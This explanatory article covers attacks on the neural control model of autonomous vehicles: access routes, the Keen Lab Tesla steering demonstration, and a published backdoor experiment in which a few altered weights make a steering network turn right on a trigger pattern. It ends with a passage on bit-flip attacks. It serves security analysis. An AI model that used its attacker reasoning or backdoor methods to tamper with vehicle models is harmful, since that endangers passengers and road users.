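# Replacing or altering the control model of an autonomous vehicle: access, effects and safeguards

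## What the control model does and where it sits in a driverless vehicle

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. In a driverless vehicle, such as a robotaxi, nobody on board is responsible for steering or braking. Much of the driving software now consists of neural networks, which are mathematical functions that engineers fit to large amounts of recorded and simulated driving instead of writing each rule by hand. The control model is the network, or set of networks, whose output decides how the vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates. That output depends on the model's weights, which are numbers in the network that are learned in training. Changing the weights changes how the vehicle drives, even if the surrounding program code stays the same.

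Attacks on the control model are a different problem from ordinary car hacking. In *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (2021), Dede, Naydenov and colleagues observed that engineers usually treated vehicle security as general digital security. They argued that learned components need more than that because their rules are implicit and come from the statistical analysis of data. A reviewer who reads the program will not find the rule for cyclists in it. Dede and colleagues described the evidence on attacks against the AI in vehicles as theoretical analysis and laboratory experiments, and warned that wider deployment could quickly change that.

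### From a camera frame to a steering command

Suppose a robotaxi is driving down a city street and a cyclist ahead drifts out of the bicycle lane on the right. A camera behind the windscreen captures a frame, which reaches the driving computer as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes a processing step that filters, synchronises and calibrates such readings, and fuses them with lidar (laser ranging) and radar data where the vehicle has those sensors. The perception model then turns the result into objects, lanes and signs, such as a cyclist 15 metres ahead moving left at half a metre per second.

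The control model works from that description. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Erfan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a layered design in which the first step is to predict where the cyclist and everyone else will be in the next few seconds. Planning then converts this prediction into a motion that the vehicle can safely carry out. The output is often a trajectory, which is a short list of positions and speeds. A conventional control routine works out the steering angle and braking force needed to follow it. Here the trajectory slows the vehicle and bends a little to the left.

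The resulting command, such as two degrees of left steering, travels over the vehicle network, the wiring and message system that connects the vehicle's computers. A safety controller, a separate and simpler computer, may limit or override the command before it takes effect. The actuators, which are the motor that turns the steering rack, the brake unit and the drive motor, act on the commands that reach them and have no information about the street. Meanwhile, the cameras capture new frames from a slightly different position, and the sequence repeats many times a second. A wrong command changes what the cameras record next, so errors can compound.

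### Separate modules or one network

In a modular stack, separate programs and networks handle perception, prediction, planning and control, and each passes a readable result to the next. Autoware and Baidu's Apollo, two open-source stacks that Haque and colleagues examine, use this design. An engineer investigating a near miss with a cyclist can check the list of objects to see whether the perception model missed the cyclist or the planner misjudged the gap. An end-to-end system uses one network to turn sensor data into driving actions, and training adjusts the whole network together. The perception and control models therefore share one set of weights, with no obvious boundary between them. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, trace the industry's shift from modular, rule-based designs to end-to-end ones.

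Tesla and Wayve both describe their systems as end-to-end. Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's evidence page for European regulators, describes a neural network at the core of its driver-assistance product, FSD (Supervised). The network learns to imitate good human driving and takes input from eight cameras. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the company's older modular code was much easier to debug, but that human values proved very difficult to write into code. Wayve, a London company, licenses its system to carmakers. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, accepted a summary of the design as sensor inputs, motion output and a gigantic network in the middle. He added that more data alone would not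 remove the network's errors, so the architecture had to be safe.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, rejects pure end-to-end systems. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a move to fewer, larger models, with an independent onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, says pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at its operating scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour a company with a long head start in testing.

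The labels also make the designs sound more different than they are. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses the sensor data, a vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle, and a decoder that generates trajectories. Training can adjust all three together, as in an end-to-end system. In operation, the parts exchange embeddings, which are long lists of numbers with no plain meaning, but also readable objects and road features that other software can check. TimesLIVE's *The startup teaching cars to drive like humans, not computers* (2026) reports that Wayve has a network that produces a safety map of the surrounding traffic and identifies safe paths. NVIDIA, which supplies driving software to carmakers, offers both an end-to-end stack and a safety-certified perception and planning stack. Soares, in *Mercedes-Benz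 Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, writes that the two will run in parallel in a Mercedes-Benz S-Class that can support future robotaxi services.

The effect of changing the control model depends largely on what else stands between its output and the wheels. In Waymo's design, a dangerous trajectory still has to pass the validation layer. Waymo says this layer is also AI-based, so it is not quite the simple safety controller described above, and it presumably has its own weights that need protecting.

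### What a weight does

A network small enough to work out by hand shows why a single number can matter. It has two inputs: the vehicle's offset from the lane centre in metres, and its heading relative to the lane in degrees. Right is positive and left is negative. Each input has one weight, and the output is a steering angle in degrees:

steering = (w₁ × offset) + (w₂ × heading)

Say that training has set w₁ to −4 and w₂ to −0.5. The vehicle is half a metre to the right of the centre and points 2 degrees to the right:

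(−4 × 0.5) + (−0.5 × 2) = −2 − 1 = −3

It steers 3 degrees to the left, back towards the centre. Now someone changes w₁ from −4 to 4 and leaves everything else alone:

(4 × 0.5) + (−0.5 × 2) = 2 − 1 = 1

The same vehicle in the same position steers 1 degree to the right, away from the centre. If its offset grows to 1 metre with the heading unchanged, it steers 3 degrees to the right, because the steering in the wrong direction increases with the offset.

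The altered network still gives the correct output in some positions. When the vehicle is exactly on the centre line with the same 2-degree heading, the first term is zero and both versions output −1, so a tester who tried only centred positions would find no difference between them.

Real networks chain many such sums together, with simple non-linear functions in between, and can have millions or billions of weights. Hardly any of these weights has a meaning as clear as "degrees of steering per metre of offset", and changing just one often has almost no effect on the driving. This makes it harder than in the toy case to produce a chosen effect, and also harder to find an alteration by inspecting the weights.

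### The stages of a model's life

Weights have a history before they reach a vehicle, and at each stage different people and machines have access to them.

| Stage | What happens | Where the weights are |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer collects and labels recordings and simulated scenes | None yet, or those of an earlier model |
| Training run | An optimisation program adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples or score well in simulation | The developer's data centre |
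| Build | Engineers convert the network for the vehicle's computer, test it and package it with other software | Build servers |
| Signing | The developer marks the approved file with a signing key, so that a vehicle can check its source and integrity | Release system |
| Update | An over-the-air update or a workshop tool carries the file to the vehicle | In transit |
| Storage | The vehicle keeps the file, even when switched off | Storage chip |
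| Memory | The driving computer loads the weights at start-up and computes with that copy | Working memory |

Waymo's account covers the early stages. An evaluation model called the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records. Waymo generates better alternatives to those moments and trains on them. It also trains the driving model by reinforcement learning in simulation, rewarding or penalising what the model does. The largest models are too big to run in a vehicle, so Waymo distils them by training smaller "student" models to reproduce what the large "teacher" models do. The student goes into the vehicle once Waymo has cleared it under its safety framework, and the cycle then repeats.

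Because of this cycle, the approved weights keep changing. Only a comparison with the version the developer approved for that vehicle can reveal an attack, because a difference from last month's model could be an approved update. Dede and colleagues drew a related conclusion, that developers should assess the security of models and data throughout the life cycle rather than at one point in development.

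More than one company may also handle the weights, because one may train the model, another may sign the update and a third may sell the car under its name. Dede and colleagues identified third-party pre-trained models as a new part of the automotive supply chain, and Haque and colleagues add outside software modules, build pipelines and the update mechanism. Waymo trains its vision-language component using Gemini, the general-purpose model of its sister company Google. Wayve supplies its model for other companies' cars, including a van that Nissan plans to deploy in Japan by March 2028.

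The last two stages are easy to confuse but should be treated separately. The vehicle steers using the copy in memory, which can differ from the approved version even when the file in storage matches it exactly.

### Who must act when the system fails

The harm a faulty control model can do depends partly on whether anybody is there to correct it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Levels 0 to 2, a human driver watches the road and must step in when something goes wrong. At Level 3, the system monitors the road, but a human must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system needs no human to take over within a limited area or set of conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere.

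The SAE level describes how responsibility is divided between the driver and the system, and is a poor guide to how capable the technology is. Tesla makes this point about FSD (Supervised), which handles city streets and junctions but remains a Level 2 system because the driver must supervise it throughout. If the driver ignores repeated warnings, the car slows to a stop. Wayve and Uber launched supervised rides in London in September 2026 (Wayve, 2026), whereas Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers at Level 4 with nobody at the wheel. NVIDIA sells one software platform for systems ranging from "Level 2++", which is not an SAE level, to Level 4, so closely related control models may run under quite different supervision arrangements.

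If an attacker changes the control model, the available fallback depends on the vehicle's level of automation. At Level 2, an alert driver can pull against a wrong steering command if there is time. A Level 4 vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. Remote assistance staff can advise it but do not steer it continuously. Any part of the Level 4 fallback that relies on the altered control model also fails.

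### AI hijacking and three neighbours

"AI hijacking" has no standard definition. Here it means making a machine's AI serve an attacker, either by changing the model or by steering it without changing it. The term is sometimes used more narrowly, for changed models only, and sometimes more loosely, for any takeover of a machine that has AI on board, even if the AI plays no part.

In model replacement, the attacker replaces the approved weights with a different set. In weight tampering, the attacker changes some of the approved weights, in storage or in memory, as in the flipped-sign example. In both cases the vehicle uses weights that the developer never approved, so comparing them with the approved file can in principle reveal the change.

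An attacker can also mislead an unchanged model by altering its inputs. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which patches that looked like dirt on the road surface caused a lane-centring system to steer left, with no change to its weights. Models that process language are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where the model will treat it as an instruction. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, lists text prompts and sensor data among the inputs to Waymo's model, but that alone does not show that words on a roadside sign could act as a prompt.

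The remaining act is to bypass the model by forging its commands. The camera frame is genuine, the perception model detects the cyclist and the control model plans a sensible path, but the steering motor receives a different command over the vehicle network. Strictly, this is not AI hijacking, because the attacker does not control the AI, though it would feel the same to a passenger.

Gupta and Passerone sort attacks by whether they reach the data, the model or the input. An attack on the training data can produce a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition chosen by the attacker. The developer then tests, approves and signs the compromised weights itself, so a comparison with the approved file would show no difference.

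After a crash, an investigator would want the weights in memory, the sensor data, the control model's output and the commands that reached the actuators. Weights that differ from the approved file suggest replacement or tampering. A command that differs from the model's output suggests forgery, unless a safety controller overrode the model or a component broke. If the weights and commands both match, the cause could be misleading input, a backdoor or an ordinary driving mistake, and the logs of one crash may not be enough to tell which.

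## What access an attacker would need

To make a vehicle drive on different weights, an attacker has to reach the weights somewhere between the training run and the driving computer's working memory. The attacker also needs permission to write, a way past any check the vehicle makes before it loads a file, and a working set of replacement weights. The replacement model has to accept the same sensor data and produce output that the surrounding software can use. Otherwise, the change will probably stop the vehicle from driving at all rather than give the attacker control of it.

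Six routes are plausible, and they differ most in how many vehicles a single success would affect.

| Route | What the attacker must hold | Stage of the model's life | Vehicles affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's build systems | An account or machine that can write to training code, model files or build servers | Training run, build, signing | Every vehicle that takes the release |
| Third-party code | Control of an outside component, or a flaw in one that the attacker can reach | Training run and build, or memory if the component runs in the vehicle | Potentially every product that includes the component |
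| Update service | Publishing rights on the update server, plus a valid signature where vehicles check for one | Update | A whole fleet, or chosen vehicles |
| Remote intrusion | A working chain of flaws from an outside connection to the driving computer | Storage, memory | One at a time, but repeatable on vehicles with the same software |
| Physical access | Time with the vehicle, tools, and a way round its checks | Storage, memory | One |
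| Maker's own remote access | The maker's credentials, or authority over the maker | Update, and often every earlier stage | A whole fleet |

### The developer's build systems

The developer's own computers are probably the most valuable target, because the weights there are still supposed to change and a new file in the model store is not suspicious in itself. An outsider would have to break in and obtain write permission, which some employees already have.

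If an attacker alters the weights before the developer's final tests, the altered weights have to pass those tests, which rules out crude changes and favours a backdoor. An attacker who alters them after the tests but before signing avoids the tests, but a developer that compares the signed file with the tested one will see the difference.

Attacks on build systems are well documented in ordinary software. Haque and colleagues cite a catalogue of 107 ways to attack a software supply chain (the outside code, tools and services that go into a product), which links them to 94 real incidents. They also cite a survey that found 4,669 malicious package files on PyPI, the public collection from which Python programmers download packages. Many of those files stole login credentials or ran commands on the machine that installed them. Developers do much of their machine-learning work in Python, so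 such a package could give an attacker initial access to the machines that train or build a driving model.

Neither figure is specific to vehicle developers, and there is little public evidence of how well the leading ones protect their build systems. Haque and colleagues credit closed developers such as Waymo and Tesla with dedicated security resources and tightly controlled hardware, but point out that being closed also means less transparency and no evaluation by the wider community.

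### Third-party code

Outside code can help an attacker if it is malicious or if it contains an accidental flaw. Malicious code carries out the attack as soon as a developer includes it. If the flaw is accidental, the attacker still has to reach the flawed code, exploit it and get from there to the weights. Most published numbers concern accidental flaws. Outside suppliers may also provide training data or pre-trained models, which an attacker could poison without touching any program code.

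Haque and colleagues looked for weaknesses in three open-source projects: Apollo, the core repository of Autoware, and openpilot, a Level 2 driver-assistance system that the company comma.ai maintains. They used static analysers, which search source code, without running it, for patterns associated with known kinds of mistake. They used Flawfinder on the C and C++ code, which handles most of the time-critical driving tasks, and Semgrep on each project's own code and the outside libraries it depends on.

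| Project | C/C++ files analysed | Weaknesses Flawfinder reported | Semgrep findings in the project's own code | Outside dependencies scanned | Semgrep findings in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 1,957 | 604 | 71 | 1,515 | 91 |
| Autoware Core | 605 | 26 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| openpilot | 432 | 310 | 57 | 314 | 1 |

The number of findings depends heavily on the tool, so these results should not be used to rank the three by how easy they are to attack. Flawfinder reported 604 weaknesses in Apollo's C and C++ files alone, while Semgrep found 71 across the project's own code. Semgrep found nothing in Autoware Core's libraries, but this means very little because it scanned no dependencies there, although a separate inventory tool also found no known flaws. One row of the published results lists 1,179 vulnerable Python files in openpilot out of 481 analysed, which cannot be right. The same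 row gives 1,179 as the number of weaknesses, so the figure probably counts findings rather than files.

The kinds of weakness are more informative than the totals. Semgrep's most frequent finding, with 34 instances, was a pattern in which outside input might be passed to the operating system as a command. An attacker who could reach such code in a running vehicle might be able to run their own commands on its computer. Haque and colleagues did not test whether anyone could do this, and they acknowledge that static analysis produces false positives and misses problems that appear only at run time. The inventory scan of Apollo's libraries found 84 components with known flaws, 10 of them critical. The critical and high-severity examples the researchers list are all in JavaScript packages, which usually serve web interfaces and development tools. None of the scans traced a path from a flaw to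 a model file.

Another experiment shows that known flaws do not always lead to a working attack. Help Net Security's *The automotive software vulnerabilities hiding in your dashboard* (2026) describes work at Télécom SudParis, a French engineering school, where researchers counted known flaws in the operating systems that carmakers use. They found 1,203 in Automotive Grade Linux and 56 in QNX Neutrino, which has a safety certification. They then built an attack on a protocol that lets programs in a car find each other's services. The attack took a service offline on Red Hat's in-vehicle system and on Tesla's software, but failed on Android Automotive, probably because that system changes its port numbers. The researchers ran all the tests in software containers on a laboratory computer, without the makers' custom kernels or hardware protections. Even the successful attacks only interrupted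 a service and did not give access to the control model's weights.

Flaws in the chip's own software are potentially more serious for a control model. A modern automotive chip can combine general processors, radio links, security modules and the accelerators that run neural networks. In *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2025) examined 180 publicly reported flaws in this kind of software and traced them to 56 modules. They warn that with so much on one chip, a flaw in a single function could compromise everything else. One of their examples is a flaw in the code that scans for Wi-Fi networks, which runs in the kernel, the part of the operating system with the widest control over the machine. Such flaws matter less for driving if a vehicle runs its control model on a separate chip from its radios, as many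 vehicles do. The sample is also selective, because the researchers' search returned 1,113 flaws and they kept only the 180 whose source code they could still inspect.

Through this route, one flaw could affect several manufacturers, because some automotive software projects use the same libraries. Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology examined such projects in a larger study, published in *Software Quality Journal* in September 2026. Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* reports that they scanned 20 automotive-related projects and identified 827 vulnerable libraries. Finding a vulnerable library in a project does not establish that any particular car contains an exploitable copy. But David Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon professor who also runs the security company Mayhem,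 said in Help Net Security's *Connected cars are racing ahead, but security is stuck in neutral* (2025) that Audi's cars, at least up to 2024, shipped with a lot of software containing well-known vulnerabilities.

### The update service

New weights normally reach a vehicle through over-the-air updates, so an attacker who controls the update service does not have to break into any vehicle. Controlling the server is usually not enough, though, because where vehicles check signatures, the attacker must also steal or misuse the developer's signing key. Without the key, the attacker could withhold updates and leave those vehicles on old weights, but could not supply new ones.

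An attacker who has both can choose how many vehicles to target. Researchers at Óbuda University and the University of Oslo warn, in a study covered by Help Net Security, that compromised software sent over the air can affect large numbers of vehicles at once. An update service can also send a file to just one vehicle. That would do less damage but might be harder to notice, because the rest of the fleet would keep driving normally and the developer's test vehicles would not receive the altered file.

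A company other than the manufacturer may run a vehicle's update service. Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and Akershus, tested two electric buses in 2025. Its *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that experts also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform that serves the bus maker Yutong and other clients. The platform's provider has since fixed them. Ruter does not describe what an intruder could have done with the flaws, so the report shows only that such a platform can have weaknesses.

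### Remote intrusion into the vehicle

A remote attacker starts with a component that accepts outside data, such as the cellular modem, the Wi-Fi connection or the cloud service behind a phone app. The attacker then needs a series of further flaws to reach the driving computer, and enough privilege there to alter files or memory.

An attacker has many possible starting points. A study in *Software Quality Journal* covers 413 reported flaws from January 2022 to September 2024. Websites, apps and cloud services accounted for 36.2 per cent, the largest share, according to Chip.pl's *Nieoczywiste zagrożenia dla samochodów?* (2026). New Atlas' *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* reports that this is nearly three times the proportion in earlier research, and that about 45 per cent of the flaws were rated high severity and another 16 per cent critical. These figures cover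 only flaws that people found and reported, so they also reflect where researchers looked.

Many of these weaknesses expose data without affecting how the car drives. In December 2024, for example, researchers revealed that location information on around 800,000 Volkswagen Group vehicles was accessible online. According to Sözcü's *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik*, Basu stressed that not every flaw allows remote exploitation or access to the driving controls. She is concerned that an intruder could move from a car's entertainment or communication system to functions that affect safety if they are poorly separated, and she recommends keeping these systems separate from safety functions.

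*Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) draws on 649 exploitable vulnerabilities, 592 of them from eight hacking competitions between January 2023 and April 2024. Vehicle flaws are hard to dismiss as theoretical given this evidence, because demonstrated exploits are better evidence than reported flaws. However, the total does not show how many of these vulnerabilities would let an attacker reach a control model.

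Keen Security Lab, the security research team of the Chinese technology company Tencent, has probably come closest publicly to replacing or altering a vehicle's control model. At the Black Hat security conference in 2018, the team presented a chain of flaws that led from a Tesla's 3G or Wi-Fi connection to its Autopilot computer, which runs the driver-assistance software. The chain gave the team root access, or full administrative control, of that computer. Tesla fixed the flaws after the team reported them.

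Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how researchers with root access steered a Model S running software from 2018. They interfered with a running program on the Autopilot computer that converts signals from the vision system into vehicle commands, and made it send their own steering angles. They could not simply inject forged steering messages, because the car protected those messages with counters, timestamps and a redundant connection. A researcher chose the angles with a gamepad connected to a mobile device, and the car fetched the commands from that device over 3G or Wi-Fi.

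How much control this gave depended on the driving mode:

- When the car was parked, the team could steer without restriction.
- After a shift from reverse to drive, the Autopilot computer behaved as though the car was parking itself, and the team could steer at speeds up to about 8 km/h.
- With adaptive cruise control on, they could steer without restriction even at high speed.
- With cruise control off, the paper claims that the steering was still vulnerable "by one chance", a phrase it does not explain.

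The team forged the commands that came after the networks on the Autopilot computer and left the networks themselves, with Tesla's weights, unchanged. The same paper's experiments with markings on the road also left the networks unchanged, and did not even need root access.

Root access would plausibly have let an attacker swap the model as well, since the networks ran on the same computer, but the team did not report trying it. They would have needed altered weights that loaded correctly and worked with the rest of the software. That is considerably more work than sending a steering angle, so forging commands is easier for an attacker who only wants to make a car swerve. Changing the model makes more sense for someone who wants the effect to continue after the connection drops, or to look like an ordinary driving error.

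Keen Lab steered its own test car, but a remote attack could affect many cars. Cars of the same model run the same software, so an attacker could exploit the same flaw in each of them until the manufacturer fixed it. In 2015, security researchers used a Jeep Cherokee's entertainment system to interfere remotely with its steering, brakes and accelerator. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to install a fix, according to Sözcü.

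### Physical access

An attacker with physical access to the vehicle can skip the radio links and work directly on the storage chip, the memory or the connectors that workshops use. They need time, equipment and some knowledge of the driving computer. If the vehicle checks its software at start-up, they must also defeat that check. The direct effect is limited to that vehicle.

The number of people with this kind of access varies a lot with how the vehicle is used. The owner of a private car always has it, and may want to change the software without meaning to hurt anyone. Cleaners and mechanics work on a robotaxi in its depot at night, and passengers ride in it during the day with no staff on board. A sensible designer would put the driving computer behind panels and locks, so a passenger alone in the cabin for a few minutes could not easily reach it. An unsupervised mechanic is a more realistic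 concern, particularly one with an authorised workshop tool that can load software without dismantling anything.

Physical access to one vehicle can also help an attacker prepare an attack on many. An attacker can buy a car and study it in private for months, looking for a flaw that also works remotely. Keen Lab learned how the Tesla's computer worked by taking its software apart and watching it run. The software file was unencrypted, so the team could read the programs once they had a copy. If every vehicle uses the same secret key or password, extracting it from one could give access to the rest. The attacker gains much less from the first car if each vehicle has its own.

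### The maker's own remote access

Manufacturers keep a remote connection to their vehicles for updates and diagnostics. An attacker who uses this connection may not need to exploit a flaw, because the connection is working as designed. The attacker could be someone who has broken into the manufacturer's systems, a dishonest employee, or a government that can give the manufacturer orders.

The best-known test of this access is Ruter's, which compared a new Yutong bus with a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. According to electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025), the test took place that summer in a disused mine, where the rock blocked mobile signals and other interference. The VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates, so Ruter considered it less interesting. Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses and could reach the control system for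 the battery and power supply over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable.

Ruter said the bus could not be operated remotely, Fortune (2025) reports. Ruter also found that the cameras had no internet connection. But electrive quotes a German outlet that claimed the investigation had shown that 850 buses in Norway could be remotely controlled from China.

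Yutong disputed the concern. In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they cover comfort, interface and diagnostic functions without affecting vehicle control. Ruter described what the connection made possible, while Yutong described how it uses the connection, so the two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Yutong's promise to ask for approval offers some protection while the company controls its own systems, but much less if an intruder takes them over, unless the bus itself blocks updates that the operator has not approved.

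Ruter is taking more of that control for itself by building firewalls, tightening its purchasing requirements and delaying signals to the buses so that it can examine updates before they arrive. The bus's simple design helps, because its critical functions have only one connection to the outside world. Singapore's Land Transport Authority said that its twenty Yutong buses had no over-the-air capability (RSIS, 2026). Income Magazine, a Romanian outlet relaying a CNBC report, says that the British and Danish authorities began looking into the risks, and that experts see them as a problem of over-the-air technology in general rather than of one maker or country.

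A human drives these buses, so the test did not directly examine changes to a control model. It is still relevant because the maker of a driverless vehicle has the same kind of access, but deeper, extending to the model's weights. An operator that buys such vehicles could copy Ruter's approach and hold each update for inspection, but it would learn little from the weights about how the vehicle will drive. Isolating the vehicle is also harder if it depends on remote assistance. Comparing the installed weights with the approved ones would not help if the maker itself had approved harmful weights. Ruter's experts compared the buses' current functions to those of a car from 2016 and warned that the risk would grow with autonomy unless protections were in place first.

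### Known attacks on vehicles in service

As of October 2026, there appears to be no public report of an attacker replacing or altering the control model of a vehicle in service. The Jeep and Tesla cases were demonstrations by researchers, and neither involved changing a model. In Ruter's case, nobody used the access to stop a bus.

Attackers do exploit vehicle software, but the available statistics are too broad to isolate attacks on driving models. Haque and colleagues cite a report by the security company Upstream that attributes 49.5 per cent of cyberattacks across the automotive sector to software vulnerabilities. The US cybersecurity agency CISA uses a stricter measure, listing only flaws that attackers are known to have used. Chip.pl reports that only 17 automotive flaws appeared on that list during the period Basu's team studied.

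The lack of reports is weak evidence that this has not happened. A company that found altered weights in one of its vehicles would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and the effects of a subtle change could pass for an ordinary driving mistake. On the other hand, driverless fleets are still small and closely watched, and criminals can make money more easily from stolen data or stolen cars. Most likely, nobody has done it yet, mainly because other attacks are easier. Confidence in that conclusion should depend on how often developers check the weights in their vehicles after an unexplained incident, and they publish very little about that.

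## Changing the model on board the vehicle

An attacker with root access to the driving computer can steer the vehicle by forging commands, as Keen Lab did, without changing the model. Changing the model's weights takes more work, so it only makes sense if it gives the attacker something that forged commands do not.

### Why an attacker might change the weights

Altered weights in the vehicle's storage take effect at every start until an update or a check removes them. A malicious program in storage can persist in the same way, which weakens persistence as a reason to alter the model. A change in working memory disappears when the computer restarts. Costales, Mao and colleagues counted this as an advantage in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), because the attack leaves no lasting change to find. An attacker therefore has to weigh persistence against the risk of leaving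 evidence.

The argument that altering weights conceals an attack is stronger. Investigators who find a malicious program can eventually work out what it does from its instructions. Costales and colleagues argue that if investigators find altered weights instead, they may never learn the purpose of the change, because nobody can reliably infer a network's behaviour from its weights. RAND's *Model Manipulation* likewise warns that modified weights can cause misbehaviour that is difficult to detect. Comparing the weights with the approved file would still reveal that they had been changed.

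An attacker may also want the vehicle to misbehave only in a particular situation, which a program that forges commands would have to recognise. This is fairly easy in a modular stack, because the program can read the perception model's list of objects. An end-to-end network may not produce such a list, so the attacker gains more there by altering the weights and using what the network has already learned to recognise.

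Altered weights need no live link, so they keep working in a tunnel and create no network traffic for a monitor to detect. A program left on the computer could work offline too. A changed model also has an advantage over forged messages, because its output goes through the vehicle's normal software, which adds the counters and timestamps that made it hard for Keen Lab to inject steering messages directly.

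An attacker who can write to the model file, or disturb the memory that holds it, may be unable to run a privileged program that forges commands. Altering the weights may then be the attacker's only way to affect how the vehicle drives.

To change the model, the attacker needs a copy of the weights, suitable test data and a way to predict how the change will affect the vehicle on the road. A changed model is also harder to cancel than a forged command. This method suits an attacker who wants the vehicle to fail under a chosen condition and is willing to prepare for it.

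### What a substitute has to match

Replacing the whole model is harder than altering a few weights, because the new model has to fit the software around it. For example, Supercombo, the driving network in openpilot, combines camera, radar and GPS data, according to *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It outputs the shape of the lane, the state of the vehicle ahead and a trajectory for the car itself, and other software turns these into steering and speed commands.

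A substitute model with the wrong number of inputs or outputs will usually fail to load. The format of the weights matters too. Between openpilot 0.8.9 and 0.10.3, comma.ai redesigned the network and moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, so a replacement file made for the older version would not fit the newer one.

The more dangerous mismatch occurs when a substitute model loads correctly but its output has a different meaning from the original's. Suppose the planning software takes the distance to the car ahead in metres, but the substitute gives it in feet. If the car is 30 metres away, the substitute outputs 98. The planner treats this as 98 metres and may accelerate.

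A substitute model may also run too slowly. If the driving software needs an output every 50 milliseconds and the substitute takes 80, its outputs arrive late or it has to skip frames. At 50 km/h the vehicle travels about 40 centimetres in the extra 30 milliseconds. Late steering corrections can overshoot and make the vehicle weave. A well-designed system would detect the missed deadlines and treat them as a fault. Altering weights in the existing network largely avoids this problem, because the computer still does the same number of calculations.

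Calibration covers both the position and angle of the sensors and the model's confidence scores. For a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, a point on the road 30 metres ahead lies about 2.9 degrees below the horizontal. If the substitute model uses a camera angle that is wrong by one degree, it will place that point at about 22 or 46 metres, depending on the direction of the error. Confidence scores matter because the planner may use them to filter objects. If it ignores objects with a score below 0.7 and the substitute gives cyclists 0.6, it will ignore cyclists that the model has detected.

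A large mismatch probably just stops the vehicle, while a smaller one may let it drive badly in ways the attacker did not choose. An attacker who wants a specific effect will therefore probably start from the approved weights and change as few as possible, as researchers did in the published experiments.

### An early experiment with a steering network

Costales and colleagues chose a network that predicts a steering angle from one camera image. It had 2,115,422 weights in ten layers. The images came from daytime drives that Udacity, an online education company, recorded for a public dataset. The researchers used 33,808 images for training and 5,614 for testing.

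They wanted the network to steer right whenever a small pattern appeared in the image, and to behave normally otherwise. They retrained it on both normal images and images containing the pattern, but allowed only a few weights in each layer to change. The smallest version allowed changes to ten adjacent weights per layer, at most 100 in all, or about 0.005 per cent of the total.

| | Normal images | Images with the trigger |
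|---|---|---|
| Original network | 98.05% | 33.16% |
| Up to 10 weights changed per layer | 98.62% | 99.73% |
| Up to 100 weights changed per layer | 99.98% | 99.93% |

The altered network scored slightly better on normal images than the original. Costales and colleagues explain that the original had not finished improving, and that retraining it on normal images alone had the same effect. This helps an attacker, because a tester who looked only at the score on normal images would see no reason for concern.

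The researchers kept the change small so that it would be hard to notice in transit to the victim. The whole network is 8.46 megabytes, but new values for 100 weights take up only 400 bytes. The attack also needs little data. With up to 1,000 weights changed per layer and only 1 per cent of the training images, about 340, the altered network still scored 99.88 per cent on normal images and 99.61 per cent on triggered ones.

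These percentages count any angle within 30 degrees of the target as correct, which is generous. On a normal image, a network that always steered straight ahead would be right whenever the recorded angle was below 30 degrees. On a triggered image the target was about 46 degrees to the right, so anything from roughly 16 to 76 degrees counted as a success. This is why even the original network scored 33.16 per cent. The threshold cannot explain the rise to 99.73 per cent, which is good evidence that the backdoor worked. The score on normal images is much weaker evidence that a car would have stayed in its lane.

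The network was run on recorded images and did not drive a car, so its errors could not affect later images or build up as they would on a road. The researchers also added the trigger to the image files, so the test did not show whether a camera on a moving vehicle would capture it reliably.

The attack assumes root or administrator access and full knowledge of the weights. Costales and colleagues wrote code that overwrote weights in a running program on ordinary Windows and Linux computers, but did not try it on a vehicle's computer. They also claimed that changing numerical data, unlike injecting faulty code, cannot crash the system, which seems too strong. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that ten or more random bit changes in a robot model's 16-bit weights could make it output values that were not numbers. The program might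 keep running, but the robot would have no usable command.

### OneFlip and the single bit

Other attacks do not need permission to write to the model's memory. Computer memory stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, as an electrical charge in a cell. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of cells so rapidly that it disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and flips bits there, including bits that belong to other programs.

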